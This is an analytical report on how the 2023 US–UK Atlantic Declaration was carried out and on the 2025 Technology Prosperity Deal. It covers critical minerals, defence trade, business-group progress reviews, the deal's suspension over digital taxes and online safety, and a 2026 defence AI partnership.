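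The governments promised to update a shared workplan for joint research within a year but had not published one by June 2024. A second meeting of the US–UK dialogue on technology and data, one of the main forums for the work, did not take place as planned in early 2024, according to Lentini and colleagues. A committee on scientific cooperation did hold its first meeting, in London on 21 May.

The reviewers listed several projects, though not all of them were new or joint:

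- **Quantum technologies.** The two countries announced a collaboration on quantum information science a few days before the declaration, so it was already under way. In January 2024 a group of British universities signed a new agreement with an American laboratory to build a quantum experiment.
- **Telecommunications.** In October 2023 Britain joined a new coalition with the United States, Australia, Canada and Japan. Its subjects include 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and Open RAN, which lets operators combine equipment from different suppliers. Britain also announced money for its own telecoms research.
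- **Semiconductors.** Britain joined the EU's Chips Joint Undertaking, a European research programme, in March 2024. The reviewers named no equivalent project with the United States, although the governments had promised to start exploring one within twelve months.

The telecoms coalition is the clearest new intergovernmental project on this list, and it closely matches the declaration's wording on Open RAN and 6G. The declaration's link to the university agreement is weaker, because scientists in the two countries regularly collaborate and the reviewers did not show that the declaration prompted this particular experiment.

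### Supply chain disruptions

The pandemic and the war in Ukraine had shown both governments how quickly a distant event could cut off essential goods. In the declaration, they promised to share analysis of supply chains for semiconductors and other critical technologies, and to consult each other promptly during a crisis. They did not create a new body to do this or say what would trigger a consultation.

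Only part of what followed is public. The White House said senior officials met in May 2024 and discussed how to stop Chinese overproduction in clean energy and other strategic industries from undermining their plans. Britain separately promised more crisis exercises and more security-cleared analysts, and later set up a Supply Chain Centre. These measures could make Britain a better partner in an emergency, but they are national projects. The best evidence that the joint promise was working would be officials warning each other early in a shortage, but much of that contact would be private.

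### The critical minerals agreement

The minerals negotiations had a much narrower purpose. Under the Inflation Reduction Act, an American buying a new electric car could receive a tax credit of up to $7,500. Half of the credit depended on where the battery's minerals came from. In 2023, at least 40% of their value had to come from the United States, a country with which it had a free trade agreement, or recycling in North America. That share was due to rise to 80%.

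Britain had no such agreement, so minerals that British companies extracted or processed did not count. An American carmaker that bought British nickel would find it harder to qualify its cars for the full credit, so it had a reason to buy elsewhere. British-built cars could not qualify in any case, because the law also required final assembly in North America.

The law did not define a free trade agreement, and the US Treasury accepted a short minerals agreement that Japan signed in March 2023 as one. Biden and Sunak planned to negotiate a similar agreement, which would cover cobalt, graphite, lithium, manganese and nickel and include labour and environmental standards.

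In October 2023 Katherine Tai, the US trade representative, reported "significant progress" in the negotiations, but in May 2024 officials were still discussing how to advance them. Lentini and colleagues found no further public news in June and called the lack of an agreement one of the declaration's biggest identifiable misses.

The two governments said little publicly about why the talks were delayed. Congress was probably part of the reason. Senior members of both parties had objected when the Biden administration concluded the agreement with Japan without their approval, and the declaration promised "congressional consultation" on the British one. The reviewers also noted that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East were taking up officials' time.

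Congress then removed the original reason for an agreement. A tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 ended the credit for cars bought after 30 September that year, so special status for British minerals could no longer help American buyers qualify for it.

Both countries still want to depend less on China for minerals. Britain has set targets of 10% domestic production and 20% recycling, with no more than 60% of supply from any one country, according to Beyond the Vote. In February 2026 the two governments signed a critical minerals arrangement at a ministerial meeting in Washington, but it does not complete the tax-credit agreement promised in 2023.

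### Defence trade

The governments had more success in defence, where they could build on AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021. American rules made it slow for the three countries to share equipment and designs, even on joint projects.

Biden planned to ask Congress to treat Britain as a "domestic source" under Title III of the Defense Production Act, which supports defence production through grants, loans and purchases. At the time, only businesses in the United States and Canada counted as domestic sources. Congress added Britain and Australia in the defence law that Biden signed in December 2023. This made British companies eligible for American support but did not guarantee them any money.

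The same law made possible an exemption from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American controls on military equipment and know-how. The State Department published a draft of the exemption on 1 May 2024, and the final version took effect on 1 September. It applies to approved organisations and excludes a list of especially sensitive technologies. In April, the Commerce Department had already removed most licence requirements for exporting dual-use goods to Britain and Australia.

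The declaration was probably not decisive in any of this. The Pentagon had sent Congress its proposal on domestic sources in April 2023, two months before Biden and Sunak met, and AUKUS gave all three governments a strong reason to act. But the exemption depended on Britain having export controls comparable to America's, so in defence, unlike in outbound investment, Britain had a clear commercial reason to align its rules with American ones.

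## How delivery was reviewed and what followed the declaration

The two governments relied on the twice-yearly ADAPT meetings to keep the declaration moving.

### The officials' meetings

On that schedule, senior officials should have met by about the end of 2023. Their first recorded meeting took place at the White House on 21 May 2024, almost a year after the announcement. Jake Sullivan and Tim Barrow, the two leaders' national security advisers, chaired it.

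According to the UK government's *Atlantic Declaration Action Plan*, the officials welcomed progress in five areas: a new dialogue on biological security, another on sanctions, the AI safety memorandum, the Data Bridge, and talks with industry about clean energy supply chains. Of these, only the Data Bridge had changed the rules for ordinary businesses. The officials also discussed export controls, investment screening and lending to developing countries, but announced no new decisions or deadlines.

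Neither government appears to have announced another ADAPT meeting. Labour won the British general election in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. That March, Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, answered a parliamentary question about what Britain had done to deliver the action plan since July 2024. According to Parallel Parliament, he named two meetings, one of a US–UK committee on nuclear energy in August 2024 and the second meeting of the investor council that November. He did not mention an ADAPT meeting, though he would have had good reason to if there had been one.

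Doughty also pointed out that the previous British government had agreed the declaration with the Biden administration. Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, wanted his own economic deal with Trump that had "advanced technology at its core". The ADAPT meetings were especially vulnerable to a change of leaders because they relied on the leaders' own staff. The Data Bridge and the two AI institutes were permanently based in government departments and agencies, and they continued after the people who had launched them left office.

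### Two reviews by a business group

BritishAmerican Business, the transatlantic trade association, reviewed progress in December 2023 and again in June 2024. Its staff grouped the declaration's announcements into sixteen commitments. They looked for evidence in government documents and press reports, consulted outside contacts and the association's trade committee, and gave each commitment a colour. In the first review, green meant that the governments had met the commitment, amber that they had partly met it or had more time to do so, and red that they had missed it or were off track.

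| Review | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| June 2024 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Lentini and colleagues attributed the change partly to the passage of time, since some commitments had one-year deadlines. But they had also relaxed the standard for a green rating. In June 2024 they gave green ratings to some unfinished commitments on which they saw substantial progress.

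The clearest example is export controls, where the reviewers rated Britain's promise of a public consultation green although the consultation was overdue and on hold. Britain's new semiconductor controls were arguably more useful, but the government had promised a consultation.

The reviewers also used some evidence twice. They listed the AI safety memorandum as progress on joint technology research and again under the promise about the AI safety summit, although the United States had already kept that promise by attending. They also counted the Data Bridge both towards its own commitment and as progress on the shared technology workplan.

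Some of the work was older than the declaration. The two governments promised to establish a joint group on energy security and affordability, but Lentini and colleagues found an official statement from February 2023 showing that it had existed since 2022. Other evidence had little to do with either government, such as an alliance between business schools that the reviewers included under space cooperation.

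The totals also counted every commitment equally, so attending a summit counted as much as concluding a minerals agreement. A better guide is the five priorities that BritishAmerican Business chose in December 2023 for their value and chance of success. By June 2024, only two of them, defence cooperation and the investor council, were rated green.

The association represents companies that want closer ties between the two countries, so it had reason to encourage both governments. Its reviewers wrote that visible progress alone "should be applauded". But these companies also wanted results, and the reviewers were open about what was missing. Their findings on individual commitments are therefore more useful than the totals.

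Critics complained most about the commitments with the tightest deadlines, where they generally saw less activity than on the open-ended ones. They pointed to the unpublished technology workplan and the stalled dialogue on technology and data. The dialogue's first session had set goals for 2023, but nobody had publicly reviewed them.

The reviewers' best evidence that the declaration itself made a difference concerned sanctions. American and British officials opened a new sanctions dialogue in July 2023, said explicitly that it delivered on the declaration, and met again in May 2024.

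### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Starmer and Trump built their technology cooperation around trade. In May 2025 their governments announced the Economic Prosperity Deal, which kept a 10% American tariff on most British goods but reduced the tariffs Trump had planned for British cars and aircraft parts. It also gave each country's farmers more access to the other's market. The two governments said they were still discussing a technology partnership.

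That partnership became the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the two leaders signed on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain. The UK government called it the "first ever UK-US tech agreement" in *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, though Biden and Sunak had announced joint plans for AI and quantum technologies two years earlier.

The text, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, covers three main fields:

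- **AI.** Science agencies in the two countries plan joint research on subjects such as cancer, rare diseases and fusion energy, and intend to share computing power. The governments also want to promote "pro-innovation" AI policies and exports of American and British chips, data centres and models.
- **Nuclear energy.** Regulators aim to review reactor designs within two years and license sites within one. Both countries aim to stop relying on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028.
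- **Quantum technologies.** A joint taskforce will develop ways to compare the performance of quantum computers. The governments also plan a competition to find useful quantum algorithms and an exchange programme for industry.

The memorandum also covers research security and 6G. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, announced a separate memorandum with the British technology department on 6G research.

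Under the Technology Prosperity Deal, the US and UK AI institutes are to work on best practices for measuring AI models and setting standards, improve their understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership.

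The memorandum's AI section never uses the word "safety" and gives the institutes a shared mission "to promote secure AI innovation". Unlike the 2024 AI safety memorandum, it includes no joint model test. But the institutes would still need to test models to understand their abilities, so their work may change less than the wording.

Unlike the declaration, the memorandum expressly states that it creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend money. *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also notes that the memorandum does not require either side to change its laws or trade rules in any specific way.

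BritishAmerican Business also reviewed this text. In *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, Lentini and Adam (2025) counted 27 commitments and welcomed the plan for a working group of ministers. They criticised the lack of clear timelines and measurable targets, and warned that many pledges resembled those of earlier administrations. They also regretted that the deal left out data flows, which the declaration had covered through the Data Bridge.

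### How the two deals differ

Biden and Sunak wanted to develop new technologies while keeping the most sensitive ones from rivals such as China. Trump and Starmer emphasized building and selling technology much more. Their memorandum has no plans to align export controls or restrict investment abroad, although it includes work on protecting research from foreign threats.

The bigger difference is that the new memorandum gives each government leverage. A government that was unhappy with progress on the declaration could do little except complain at the next meeting. The memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, so either side could hold up the technology work if the trade talks stalled. This condition suited Washington better because the Americans had more unmet demands in those talks.

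The condition also affects the follow-up meetings, because the six months within which the ministers' working group is to meet begin only when the memorandum becomes operative. Lentini and Adam counted from the signing and expected the group to meet by mid-March 2026.

### The £31 billion of company pledges

Much of the publicity in September 2025 was about corporate investment. The British government announced £31 billion of it alongside the deal, mostly for data centres and other AI infrastructure. Microsoft accounted for £22 billion and Google for £5 billion. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, pledged £1.5 billion, and the software company Salesforce pledged £1.4 billion.

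It is hard to say how much of this the deal produced. Microsoft's figure includes the running costs of its British operations over four years. Google's covers two years of research and engineering as well as construction, including work at Google DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory. Ministers credited the whole £31 billion to American technology companies, but the amounts they listed reach that total only if they include more than £1 billion from AI Pathfinder, a British company.

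OpenAI's contribution was Stargate UK, a data centre project with the British company Nscale and the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI pulled out of its investment in April 2026, according to a Guardian report cited in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). The government had not published a separate figure for OpenAI, so the amount it withdrew cannot be subtracted from the total. Kirkwood adds that the British public largely opposes building the data centres on which the deal depends.

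### The dispute over taxes, online safety and food

On 16 December 2025, three months after the signing, the United States suspended the deal. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that work would resume once Britain made "substantial progress" in the trade talks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). His condition closely matched the one in the memorandum.

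The Americans had three main complaints:

- **Digital taxes.** Britain charges a 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The government had just decided to keep the tax, which raises about £800 million a year from American technology companies, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*.
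- **Online safety.** The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has been able to enforce those duties since March 2025, TechInformed explained.
- **Food.** American officials wanted Britain to relax rules that keep out some American farm products. They had similar complaints about standards for industrial goods.

A British official told City AM that the Americans were "hardball negotiating" and that Britain would stand its ground. Publicly, the government said it hoped to resume work as soon as possible.

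Talks restarted on a small scale two months later. On 25 February 2026, Angela Christy of Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that officials were discussing civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion energy. According to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister, told Parliament the next day that the two governments were still talking about "resuming work" on the deal. His answer suggests they had not yet restored the whole programme.

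The wider trade deal was also progressing unevenly. Britain had gained a quota for beef exports, and the two governments had agreed the text of an arrangement on drug prices. But negotiations on steel and aluminium had stalled, and there had been little progress on the regulations the Americans disliked, according to BritishAmerican Business' *UK US Economic Prosperity Deal One Year Progress Review*.

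British ministers still regarded the technology deal as a useful model. In June 2026 Peter Kyle, the business secretary, suggested that Britain and the EU explore a similar partnership (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer the following month. Before taking office, he had suggested that he would enforce technology rules more firmly and drop Starmer's "tech boosterism", according to Kirkwood. But PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reported that days before he became prime minister, British diplomats were trying to reassure Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology companies.

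By late October 2026 the deal had only partly resumed. Kirkwood called its return tentative and wrote that the talks on digital taxes and online safety remained stalled.

### What Britain might give up

Kirkwood and other critics fear that Britain will weaken its own rules to revive the deal. In August 2026 Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the digital tax with Washington, and campaigners urged ministers not to trade it away. Kirkwood cites a Politico report that the government meant to keep the tax until an international replacement was ready.

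Other critics worry about dependence. Fattahi (2025) argued in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* that the suspension exposed a weakness in Britain's strategy of attracting American investment while keeping control of its own regulation. British organisations that rely on American companies for computing power may find it hard to change suppliers or keep control of their data.

The government argues that Britain needs American money and expertise to develop a strong AI industry of its own. Ministers said that joint research could bring new medicines to patients sooner, that faster licensing would help build nuclear power stations, and that a new AI zone in north-east England could create more than 5,000 jobs. BritishAmerican Business broadly supports the deal and wants the government to reconsider the digital tax, as do many of the American companies that pay it.

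Britain had not given up the tax or the Online Safety Act by late October, so the critics' main fear had not come true. But the fear was reasonable, because Starmer's government had nearly cut the tax in return for lower tariffs, and Trump has since threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes.

The technology deal alone would be a poor reason for Britain to make concessions. Britain would lose about £800 million a year in return for a memorandum that guarantees no public money, and companies can withdraw their pledges whatever the two governments agree. Avoiding high tariffs on British exports would be a much stronger reason. If Britain does concede, the technology deal will probably be a minor part of the bargain.

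### The 2026 defence partnership on AI

Defence cooperation continued during the dispute. On 22 September 2026, as Burnham travelled to New York for his first meeting with Trump, his office announced that the two countries were starting work on an AI and autonomy partnership. The British Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the US Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office plan to develop AI and autonomous systems that both countries' forces can use together, partly to detect threats to shipping lanes, airspace and other critical infrastructure.

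*Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) links the partnership to AUKUS rather than to the declaration or the Technology Prosperity Deal. A week earlier, Britain and the United States had fired a torpedo from Excalibur, a 12-metre underwater drone built in Plymouth, through an AUKUS project. It was the first time either country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine.

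The announcement came two days before news that the White House had asked for new models to be withheld from British testers. The Trump administration was therefore offering Britain closer cooperation on military AI while restricting its access to the most advanced commercial models.
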